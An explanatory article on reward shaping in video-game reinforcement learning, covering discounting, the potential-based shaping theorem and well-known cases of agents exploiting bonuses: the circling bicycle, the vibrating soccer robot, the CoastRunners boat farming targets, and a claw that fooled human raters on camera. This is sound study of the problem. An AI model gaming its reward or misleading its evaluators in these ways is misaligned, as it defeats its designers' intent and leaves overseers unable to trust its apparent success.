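# Dense reward shaping in video-game reinforcement learning and how agents exploit it

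## Why game-playing agents are given extra rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and over many attempts shifts its behaviour towards actions that brought more reward. Games suit this method because they run fast on a computer and most already keep score. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) dates one turning point to 2013, when a simple neural network learned to play Atari games using only the pixels on the screen.

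Many games reward the player only for a distant achievement that an agent acting at random almost never reaches. Researchers therefore add their own rewards for signs of progress, such as entering a new room, defeating an enemy or gaining a level. This practice, called reward shaping, often works, but its characteristic failure is that the agent collects the added rewards without making progress.

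### The basic terms, in one game

In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s, an explorer climbs and jumps through a labyrinth of rooms with traps. The state is the full situation of the game at one moment, including where the explorer stands, where the enemies are, and whether the key is still on its ledge. An action is one input from the player. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent picks one of 18 actions every four frames. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training changes that policy. An episode is one run of the game from a starting state to a reset, which in Atari games usually happens when the player loses the last life.

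The first room has few rewards. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 100 points for fetching the key and 300 for opening a door, with no reward between those two steps.

What training maximises is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.99, the key is worth 100 points and is 100 steps away, and the door is worth 300 points and is 200 steps away. The key then adds 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37, to the return, and the door adds 300 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 40. Measured from the start, the return is about 77, though the screen shows 400 points at the end of the run.

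Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no natural end. It also changes which behaviour is best. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a toy problem where one branch leads to a small reward nearby and the other to a much larger one further away. The best policy takes the small reward when the discount factor γ is below 0.5 and goes for the larger one when γ is above 0.5.

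### Where a sparse reward breaks down

A sparse reward is one that arrives only for rare events, such as winning the game. The key in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge is a fairly mild example, but it is still very hard to reach. The explorer has to get down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, treat the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of completing these five stages. If each stage had a one in ten chance of success, for example, the chance of getting the key would be one in 100,000. They report that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

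They also study a simpler version of the problem, a row of N positions along a cliff. At each position, one action moves the agent forward and the other drops it off the edge and returns it to the start. The only reward is at the far end. A random agent needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to reach it once, which is about a million steps for 20 positions and a billion for 30.

An agent has nothing to learn from until its first success. The training algorithm compares what different actions earned, and if they all earned zero, it has no basis for preferring one over another. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes running A3C, a standard algorithm of the time, on Montezuma's Revenge for more than 200 million frames. The agent's score settled at 0, and the actions it had learned to choose tended to kill its character almost at once.

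Whether a reward comes too rarely for an agent to learn from it depends on how good the agent is to begin with. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a video-generating model that was rewarded only for solving a puzzle. The model solved 66% of the mazes before this training and 73% after 1,000 steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots, it started at 2.4% and finished at 2.5%.

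Even when the reward arrives, it may come too late to show which action earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The discount factor, γ, gives a rough estimate of how many steps later a reward can arrive and still count. This estimate, called the effective horizon, is 1/(1−γ), the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of γ = 0.99, for which the effective horizon is about 100 steps.

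Modern games can run for thousands of steps. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2, where one game takes about 20,000 steps. In the Game Boy role-playing game Pokémon Red, the player picks a first Pokémon near the start, and that choice affects a fight with a gym leader more than 3,000 steps later. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained their agent with a horizon of about 333 steps, so the outcome of the fight has almost no effect on how the agent learns to choose its first Pokémon.

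| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 3,000 steps away | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | practically zero | common default |
| 0.997 | 333 steps | 0.0001 | Pokémon Red |
| 0.9993 | about 1,400 steps | 0.12 | Dota 2, with added rewards |
| 0.99996 | 25,000 steps | 0.89 | Dota 2, reward for win or loss only |

Raising γ is the obvious response and helps up to a point, but it also makes learning noisier, because each reward then affects the credit given to thousands of actions, most of which had nothing to do with it. Berner and colleagues got better play with horizons of six to twelve minutes of game time, though they started from an already skilled agent. Pleines and colleagues tried γ values up to 0.9995 and kept 0.997.

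### What researchers pay for

A dense reward arrives often, for small signs of progress. Reward shaping makes a sparse task denser by adding rewards, called shaped bonuses, to the task's own. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* reports that A3C failed on Montezuma's Revenge until the agent was rewarded for reaching places in the first room that the researchers had picked by hand. Its mean score then rose from 0 to 400, and it consistently got out of the room.

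Reward shaping can use penalties as well as rewards. Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, use car racing as an example. In theory, a reward at the finish line is enough. A penalty for hitting walls steers the agent away from driving that never helps, and a small penalty for each moment that passes encourages it to finish quickly. Someone who knows the track has to choose all of these rewards and penalties.

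The extra rewards in games usually come from a few standard sources. The simplest is points, if the game awards them often enough. In fighting games, the reward can be based on damage. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fighting game in which the baseline agents could not learn to play well from +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the researchers added a weighted sum of damage dealt and damage taken. They assumed that a policy that wins more would also earn more of this reward. That assumption is reasonable when the round ends once the opponent's health runs out, but much less safe when the agent can collect bonuses without limit.

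Role-playing and strategy games also have items, money, experience points and levels that can be rewarded. The reward list for OpenAI Five shows how detailed this can get. An agent receives 0.006 for each unit of gold gained, 0.002 for each experience point and 5 for winning the game, and loses 1 when its hero dies. Destroying a barracks, one of the enemy's buildings, earns 6, which is more than winning does. However, every reward except the one for winning is multiplied by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so the barracks reward falls to about 1.3 by the half-hour. A hero's gains in gold add reward, but its losses don't subtract any. Berner and colleagues modelled the list only loosely on potential-based shaping, which subtracts reward for lost progress as well as adding it for gains, and they note that its guarantees do not carry over.

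A novelty bonus encourages exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching places or observations it has not encountered before. Designers have to define what counts as new. *#Exploration* (2016) took the explorer's position, room number and some other details directly from the memory of Montezuma's Revenge, and rewarded rarely visited combinations. The best agent of this kind scored 3,500. When the details included the positions of enemies in the first two rooms, the average score fell to 1,672, perhaps because the same spot now counted as new each time an enemy had moved.

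The game's memory also holds story flags, which are markers that change when the player has, for instance, beaten a certain opponent or spoken to a certain character. A researcher who runs the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console, can read these flags and reward the agent for each one that changes.

### When agents manage without

Agents can sometimes learn to play well from a sparse reward alone. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an agent that reached superhuman play in an online strategy game after training only on a reward for winning or losing, even though games lasted about 730 turns. Shaping did help early on. In a controlled comparison, the shaped agents led by 150 points on the Elo rating scale after 24 hours of training, which corresponds to winning about 70% of games, but by only 90 points after 48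 hours. In a small-scale Dota 2 experiment, an agent trained without the bonuses learned much more slowly but still came to beat a hand-written bot consistently.

Both agents learned by self-play, against copies of themselves. One side wins every game that isn't drawn, so there are still rewards to learn from even when both sides play badly. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) adds that an opponent of equal strength keeps new strategies within the agent's reach. An agent exploring a maze alone has no opponent to help it in these ways.

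Other methods can also help agents find rare rewards in single-player games. Salimans and Chen recorded one good playthrough of Montezuma's Revenge and started the agent just before a reward, moving the starting point back whenever it succeeded often enough. The agent eventually scored 74,500 points. Mhammedi and Cohan explore without reinforcement learning. Their program searches the game for promising states by returning to saved positions, and a policy then learns from the routes it finds. Among methods that use no knowledge specific to the game, theirs has the best results so far on Montezuma's Revenge and two similar games, by a wide margin.

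These methods need a demonstration or a game that can jump to any saved state, while shaping needs only a few lines of code and someone who knows the game. This probably explains much of shaping's appeal.

### The goal, the score and the bonuses

The researcher's goal, the game's score, and the shaped bonuses are easy to confuse. The goal is what the researcher wants, such as an agent that can finish the game. The score counts whatever the game's publisher chose to count. The shaped bonuses are extra rewards that the researcher adds for training. Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, gives a reward only when a soup is delivered. *CooT* (2025) describes the common practice of adding bonuses for the steps toward a delivery and gradually reducing them to zero, so that only the game's own reward is left by the end of training.

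Researchers have trained agents for the boat-racing game CoastRunners and the dungeon game NetHack on the in-game score, which increases often enough to act as a dense reward without an invented bonus. But the score already differs from the game's goal, because publishers design it to entertain people who know what the game is about.

### How PPO learns from rewards

Several of the best-known game agents, including OpenAI Five, learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The agent plays for a while with its current policy, then updates it. A value function predicts how much return to expect from each state, and the update makes actions more likely if they turned out better than predicted and less likely otherwise. To keep one lucky batch from wrecking the policy, PPO removes the incentive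 to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion per round, typically 20%. If the agent took an action 10% of the time, for example, there is no benefit to raising that above 12% until it has played again.

### Three ways to exploit a dense reward

Because nothing in this procedure refers to the designer's goal, PPO will strengthen a policy that earns high reward even if it defeats the designer's purpose. This is called reward hacking, or specification gaming, which *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) defines as exploiting the literal reward in a way that departs from the designer's intent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates cases in which the agent games a flawed reward from cases in which it breaks the intended limits of its environment. Exploits of shaped bonuses mostly fall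 into the first group, and three forms recur in games.

Farming, or grinding, means collecting the same easy bonus over and over instead of advancing. It requires a source of reward that refills or that the agent can trigger repeatedly.

Event skipping occurs when an agent bypasses a story event that the game eventually requires, because other rewards are easier to reach. The return can keep rising after the skip until the agent reaches a point it cannot pass without the missing event.

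A loop is a repeated sequence of states or actions. It is an exploit if each repetition earns reward, but not if the agent is just stuck, as when it keeps walking into the same wall and earns nothing.

Farming a bonus is often the optimal behavior under the reward function. For example, an agent might be able to either collect a bonus of 1 every 20 steps forever or walk 500 steps to a goal that gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent should farm, because the bonuses are worth about 4.5 in total and the goal about 0.7. With γ = 0.999, it should go to the goal, which is worth 61 against 49 for the bonuses. With γ = 0.9995, it should farm again, at 99 against 78, because it gives weight to a much longer stream of bonuses.

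## A simulated bicycle, a soccer robot and the theorem they led to

Agents were exploiting reward bonuses well before researchers trained them on Atari games. Two cases from outside video games, a simulated bicycle and a soccer-playing robot, became standard warnings about reward shaping in the 1990s. They led to a theorem, published in 1999, about which bonuses a designer can add without changing the best policy.

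### The bicycle that rode in circles

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, wanted an agent to learn to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a particular place. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing half. The simulated bicycle had a vertical front fork, which simplified the equations but made the bicycle harder to ride. At each time step the agent received the angle, speed and acceleration of the bicycle's lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight to one side. The only reward was a penalty for falling over.

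The penalty for falling was enough to learn from. A beginner falls on nearly every attempt, so the agent received the penalty often and could soon tell better steering from worse. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres, and the agent could later stay up for 30 or 40 metres. Across 40 agents, an agent fell about 500 times on average before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

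A reward for reaching a distant goal would have been much sparser, so Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used shaping in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the 1999 theorem, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

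If the goal lies well outside the circle, half of each lap brings the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer to it, depending on the radius, and earns a reward. The other half takes the bicycle back the same distance without a penalty, so the agent can then earn the same reward again. A bicycle can't reverse, so riding in a circle is a natural way to repeat the rewarded half.

The first reward function failed, but Randløv and Alstrøm eventually trained an agent that balanced the bicycle and rode it to the goal.

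### The robot beside the ball

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe the bicycle's circling and a second case, a soccer-playing robot. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball, which seems sensible, since a team needs the ball to score. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

The case is an anecdote rather than a controlled experiment, so it can't show how often such a reward goes wrong, but the mechanism is clear enough. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* presents the case as a hypothetical in which the agent alternates between two states, touching the ball and not touching it, because it gets a reward for each new contact and no penalty for losing contact.

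The reward functions for the bicycle and the robot share a flaw. They reward the agent for a change in one direction but don't penalize it for reversing that change. The healing reward in Pokémon Red, discussed later, has the same flaw.

### A corridor with the same flaw

A corridor example small enough to work out by hand shows how large the effect can be. The agent starts at position 0, the goal is at position 4, and each action moves the agent one step forward or back. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step forward but no penalty for a step back. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

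An agent that walks straight to the goal collects the bonus four times, and the 10 on top of the last one:

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ × 11 ≈ 13.6

An agent that steps forward, back, forward and back again collects 1 on every other step, forever:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

So pacing is worth more than three and a half times as much as finishing.

The agent can earn slightly more, about 51.2, by walking to position 3, right beside the goal, and pacing there. This is a lot like what the robot did with its ball. Anyone who watched only the first three steps would think the agent had learned the task.

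A larger reward at the goal would help, but it would have to be nearly 49 before stepping into the goal beat pacing next to it. A lower discount factor would also help. With γ = 0.9, walking to the goal is worth 10.7 and pacing from the start is worth 5.3, but the effective horizon is then only ten steps.

Without discounting, an agent can earn more by repeating a loop with a positive net reward than by reaching the goal, however large the goal's reward is. Klassen gives an example with four positions in a row, where every step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step forward earns an extra 3. A step forward followed by a step back therefore nets 1 point. After a little over a hundred such pairs, the agent has earned more than it would have by going straight to the goal, and it can keep earning.

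The obvious fix, subtracting 1 for each step back, nearly works. The agent gains 1 for a step forward and loses 1 when it steps back, but discounting reduces the later loss to 0.99, so each round trip leaves a net gain of 0.01. Over an endless run, the discounted total is about 0.5, which is harmless in this corridor. The 1999 theorem gives a correction that removes this gain exactly.

### The theorem and its proof

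The designer first gives every state a score, called its potential and written Φ(s). It might be the number of steps taken along the corridor, or minus the distance to a goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then the discounted change in that score:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent trains on the sum of F and the game's own reward. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with this bonus exactly when it is optimal without it. This holds for any function Φ of the state, even a badly chosen one.

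The proof consists of adding up the bonuses over a run. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. With each bonus discounted by the time it arrives, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens to Φ(s₂), and to every other potential between the first and the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. What remains is

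γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the run goes on forever, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't control where it starts, so the shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and the policy that was best before is still best.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops an analogy with physics. A hiker's gain in potential energy depends on the heights at the start and end of the walk, not on the path between them. Similarly, the agent can't gain anything by taking a roundabout path through the potentials.

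Beyond the theorem itself, the argument also proves that the whole ranking of policies stays the same, because every policy's value shifts by the same amount. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, which is reassuring because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

### The corridor again

Suppose the potential Φ in the corridor is the position number, so that it is 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the first four positions, but 0 at the goal, for reasons explained below. The first step forward now gives a reward of 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, the second 0.98 and the third 0.97. The last step gives the goal's reward of 10 plus a bonus of 0 − 3, for a total of 7. The discounted sum of these rewards is 9.70, exactly the same as without the bonuses, since 10 × 0.99³ is also 9.70.

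The pacing agent receives a reward of 0.99 for stepping forward from the start and a penalty of 1 for stepping back. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.99, and the net reward for each round trip is zero.

| Reward function | Walking to the goal | Pacing from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 9.70 | 0 |
| +1 forward, nothing for a step back | 13.64 | 50.25 |
| +1 forward, −1 back | 13.64 | 0.50 |
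| Potential-based, with Φ = 0 at the goal | 9.70 | 0 |

The total reward is the same as with no shaping, but the agent can start learning before it reaches the goal, because its first step forward already gets more reward than a step back would.

The agent can still get a negative reward for making progress. In a corridor of 200 steps with the same kind of potential, a step forward from position 150 gives 0.99 × 151 − 150, or −0.51. A step back gives −2.49, so stepping forward is still better by 1.98.

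If the designer used minus the distance to the goal instead, the same two steps would give +1.49 and −0.49, again a difference of 1.98. With this potential, an agent that stood still at position 150 would receive +0.5 on every step. Farming this bonus over an endless run would earn a discounted total of 50, but walking to the goal from there earns the same 50 in shaping plus the goal's own reward.

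### What the converse claims

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, the "necessity" half of the theorem, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection, restates. If a bonus F does not have the potential-based form for any choice of Φ, then there are a transition function (the rules for how actions lead from one state to another) and a reward function for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it.

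A one-sided bonus would ruin the best policy in some game, but a designer who adds one doesn't know whether it will do so in the game at hand. In the corridor, it does if the reward for reaching the goal is 10. If that reward is 60, the same bonus does no harm, because walking to the goal is worth 62.2 and the best form of pacing is still worth 51.2.

A bonus that isn't potential-based can still be safe, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Whether it is safe depends on the details of the game, such as how large the real reward is and how quickly the agent can repeat whatever earns the bonus.

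The original proof of the converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the game works, so its counterexample to a given bonus might be a game where the agent can jump between distant parts of the map. A designer who knows that characters walk from one square to the next might hope that this knowledge makes more kinds of bonus safe.

Jenner and colleagues show that even when the designer can rule out some transitions, potential-based bonuses are often still the only ones that are safe in every game that fits what the designer knows. For example, the designer might know that teleportation is impossible in a grid of squares but be unsure where the walls are. The result requires that, wherever a state could lead to two different next states, the designer hasn't ruled out that the agent can choose between them by choosing different actions.

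Designers who know more about the environment have other options. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies. The simplest is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. A designer who knows the odds of each outcome of an action can also move reward between those outcomes while keeping the average the same. For instance, if every attack has a 50% chance of hitting, giving a reward of 2 for a hit and nothing for a miss leads to the same optimal policies as giving 1 for every attack.

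They also describe all the reward changes that keep the optimal policies in a given game. But checking whether a bonus is one of these changes requires knowing which actions are optimal, and a designer who knew that would have little need for shaping.

### Where the episode ends

In the proof, the run goes on forever so that the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) disappears. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) therefore states the guarantee for tasks that never end and tasks with an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave. When there is no discounting, Klassen also requires that the absorbing state give no further reward and that every policy eventually reach it.

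Game-playing agents, however, usually train in episodes that end. The leftover term then stays in the sum, and it depends on where the agent finishes, which the agent can influence.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example with two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent is one step from both, in a state with potential 0. With shaping, the return is 1,000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent should therefore take the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which covers practically every discount factor in use.

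His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The agent then loses whatever potential it had built up on the last step, as it did with the −3 in the corridor. Leaving out the bonus on the final step is not enough, because the states just before the two exits could have different potentials and cause the same problem.

Zero is the safe value because any other constant c leaves a term γⁿc, which depends on the episode's length. A positive c would reward the agent for ending the episode early, and a negative c would reward it for prolonging it.

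In an extreme case, every state in the corridor, including the goal, has a potential of −100. Each step then earns a bonus of (0.99 − 1) × (−100) = 1, whatever the agent does. In a game that never ended, this bonus would not change which policy is best, because every policy would collect the same 100 in total from it. In the corridor, the agent collects 100 if it never finishes and 13.6 if it walks to the goal, so it should stay out of the goal. Setting the goal's potential to zero adds a large reward to the last step. Walking to the goal is then worth 109.7, and staying out is still worth 100.

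The rule also applies to time limits. If a researcher resets the game after a fixed number of steps, the agent's state at that point counts as an ending, and its potential has to be zero for that run. Grześ notes that the same state can keep its normal potential in runs where the agent only passes through it. An agent that can't see the clock can't anticipate this final adjustment to its reward, so the adjustment probably adds some noise to learning.

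Taking back the shaping reward at the end of an episode also limits what this kind of shaping can do. Suppose a designer rewards the agent for each new map tile to make it explore more than the game's own reward justifies. If the state includes the number of visited tiles, the designer can use that number as the potential. But the agent then loses the value of all its tiles when the episode ends, so the tile rewards add up to nothing over the whole run. Potential-based shaping can show the agent sooner that an action was good, but it can't make a behavior worthwhile if the original reward doesn't support it.

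### Choosing a potential

The theorem permits any potential, but some are far more useful than others. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, which is the return the best policy would get from there. In the corridor without bonuses, these values are 9.70, 9.80, 9.90 and 10 for the first four positions, and 0 for the goal. If the designer uses them as the potential, every step towards the goal gives a total reward of exactly 0, including the last, where the prize of 10 and the shaping reward of −10 cancel. Every step back gives about −0.2. The agent no longer needs to plan, since it can recognise a mistake from the next reward.

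Someone who already knew these values would have solved the game. Klassen concludes that a designer should try to approximate them, as Ng and colleagues did in experiments on two small grid worlds.

In the first experiment, the agent had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite corner. Each step gave a reward of -1, with no discounting. A move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal therefore makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so a reasonable estimate of a state's value is minus the number of squares left, divided by 0.8. Ng and colleagues tested this estimate as the potential, along with a version half as large.

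The second grid is closer to a role-playing game with story events. The agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. Ng and colleagues roughly guessed how many steps a direct trip to the goal would take. They treated each flag as a fifth of the work, so collecting one raised the potential by a fifth of that guess. They also tried a more finely tuned estimate, and report that such potentials can shorten learning substantially.

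These were tiny problems, and the designers had a good idea of what the values should be. Values are harder to estimate in games with hidden rules and thousands of steps. Researchers have since extended the theorem, for example to potentials that change over time, and tested it on larger tasks.

### Shaping as a starting guess

The theorem describes the best policy, which an agent might find only after a very long time. It does not guarantee anything about what the agent will have learned after a day of training. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), a note that first appeared in 2003, explains why the two are so different.

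Many learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, each of which estimates the return the agent will get if it takes a certain action in a certain state and acts well afterwards. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent updates an entry after each step. It adds the reward it just received to the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards that total.

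Wiewiora compares two such learners. The first starts with, for example, a table of zeros and receives potential-based bonuses. The second receives no bonuses, but each entry in its table starts at the potential of the state. He proves that if both go through the same experiences, they make the same corrections.

One step in the corridor shows why. Suppose both learners move from position 1 to position 2 before either has learned anything. The first receives a bonus of 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98, and since all its estimates are zero, its error is 0.98. The second receives no reward, but its initial estimates are 1 for position 1 and 2 for position 2, so its error is also 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98. Both learners change their table entry by the same amount, so the difference between the two tables stays the same and the next step again produces equal errors.

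That difference is the potential of the state. It is the same for every action available there, so it doesn't change which one looks best. Any learner that chooses by comparing the actions in a state will behave identically in both cases, whether it always takes the best-looking action or mixes in random exploration in one of the usual ways.

Potential-based shaping can be seen as giving the agent a starting guess about how good each state is. With enough experience the agent corrects any errors in the guess, which is why shaping doesn't change which policy is best. The time needed to correct them depends on how good the guess was.

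Wiewiora warns that poorly chosen starting values can greatly slow learning in tasks where the agent has to find a goal. If the values are too low, the time needed to reach the goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the game has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, which is much slower. High starting values help because the agent's estimates for actions it has tried fall below those for actions it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones. With low values, it may settle for the first mediocre option it finds.

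A potential can also encourage an agent to go the wrong way. Suppose a door is just behind a wall, and the only route to it begins by leading away. If the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the door, the first steps of that route all earn less shaping reward than staying close to the wall. The theorem guarantees that the route is still optimal, but an agent with limited training time may never move away from the wall.

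*Reinforcement Learning* restricts Wiewiora's equivalence to the tabular case, where every state has its own entries. In that case, he recommended setting the table's starting values instead of using bonuses. Agents that play modern video games use neural networks, in which a change made for one state also affects the estimates for many others, so a designer can't set the starting values one at a time. Wiewiora thought shaping might still be useful where the states are continuous and a table is impossible, but he left that case for future research to analyze.

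## CoastRunners and StarCraft II: rewards that refill

The agent that rode a bicycle in circles around its starting point had to ride away from the goal before it could earn the same reward again. In some games the agent doesn't have to undo its progress, because the source of the reward reappears on its own.

### The boat in the lagoon

The best-known case comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a December 2016 OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most players of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, understand that they should finish the course quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress itself.

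OpenAI trained agents on CoastRunners through Universe, its software for training and measuring AI agents. The company used the game's own score as the reward, assuming a high score would mean a well-run race. It also included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle there, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, and it didn't finish the race. Yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players. According to OpenAI, completing the course normally can't earn as high a score.

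The post is short and gives no raw scores, training algorithm or discount factor. It shows that the failure happened, but not how likely other agents are to fail the same way. Dharna and colleagues (2026) describe CoastRunners as an Atari game in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard set of Atari games for research, but OpenAI reported using Universe.

Dharna and colleagues also point out that the agent's behavior depended heavily on the map. If the targets had been in slightly different places, or there had been no lagoon, the same reward would probably not have led the agent to circle forever. A researcher therefore can't judge a reward function without looking at the game it is used in.

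### Why circling pays

The course holds a limited number of points, but the boat can keep earning them in the lagoon for as long as the game runs. As an invented example, suppose the course has 60 targets worth 1 point each, one every 10 steps, and the boat passes the lagoon after the tenth. Finishing the race takes another 500 steps and earns another 50 points. A circle in the lagoon takes 50 steps and earns 3 points at the end.

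This lagoon yields 0.06 points per step, less than the course's 0.1. Without discounting, the circling boat still overtakes the racing boat's 50 points on its 17th circle, after 850 steps, and it has earned 120 points after 2,000 steps. A prize at the finish line would only delay the point at which circling earns more than racing.

With discounting, the better choice depends on how far ahead the agent looks. These are the values of the two options as the boat reaches the lagoon:

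| Discount factor γ | Finishing the course | Circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 39.1 | 58.5 |

Raising the discount factor γ makes this trap worse, because racing is a better choice than circling only if the agent is short-sighted. At γ = 0.999, the finish line would have to be worth about 32 points to make racing the better choice, which is more than half the value of all the targets on the course.

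OpenAI's figures don't reveal whether the real lagoon gave points faster than the course or only for longer. Either would be enough.

### What OpenAI proposed

Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies as research directions but did not report testing any on CoastRunners. One was to have the agent learn from human demonstrations. Nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race, so an agent that copied them would too. This avoids writing a reward function, but an agent that only imitates will probably not play much better than the people it learned from.

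Another proposed fix was to have people rate the agent's episodes or share control with it. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. That is plausible, since anyone can see that a boat circling in a lagoon isn't racing. Human judgement is less reliable when the failure is hard to see. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which people judged from video whether a robotic claw was holding an object. The agent learned to hold the claw in front of the object so that it looked like a successful grasp on camera. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

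The last suggestion was to train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward function, which for a racing game would presumably prioritise finishing the race. Clark and Amodei raised two objections to this themselves. An agent used to games where driving off the road has only minor consequences might treat it as unimportant in a setting where the stakes are much higher. And if a neural network infers the reward function, it may assign high rewards to situations that don't correspond to any sensible goal. An agent that maximises reward could then find those situations, much as the boat found the lagoon.

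### The boat race on a grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a version of the CoastRunners problem small enough to check by hand. The environment is a 5×5 grid, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses it. Inside the outer wall, a ring of eight cells surrounds a central block. The middle cell on each side of the ring is an arrow tile pointing clockwise.

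The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point on each of the episode's 100 steps. Leike and colleagues also keep a second score, hidden from the agent, which measures the behavior they want as the boat's clockwise movement minus its counter-clockwise movement.

A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrow tiles, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points. Over 100 steps, a boat that races perfectly earns 50. A boat that repeatedly steps onto one arrow tile and back off earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps, which also comes to 50. Both boats receive the same sequence of rewards, alternating between +2 and −1. In CoastRunners the agent scored more by circling than it could have by racing, but here the two strategies earn the same visible reward and differ only in the hidden score.

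Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They ran each algorithm 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C in particular was unstable. With both algorithms, the agents learned to collect a high visible reward by moving back and forth instead of completing the race. Laps would have earned just as much, so the agents most likely learned this because moving between two cells is easier to stumble on and learn than a route through eight.

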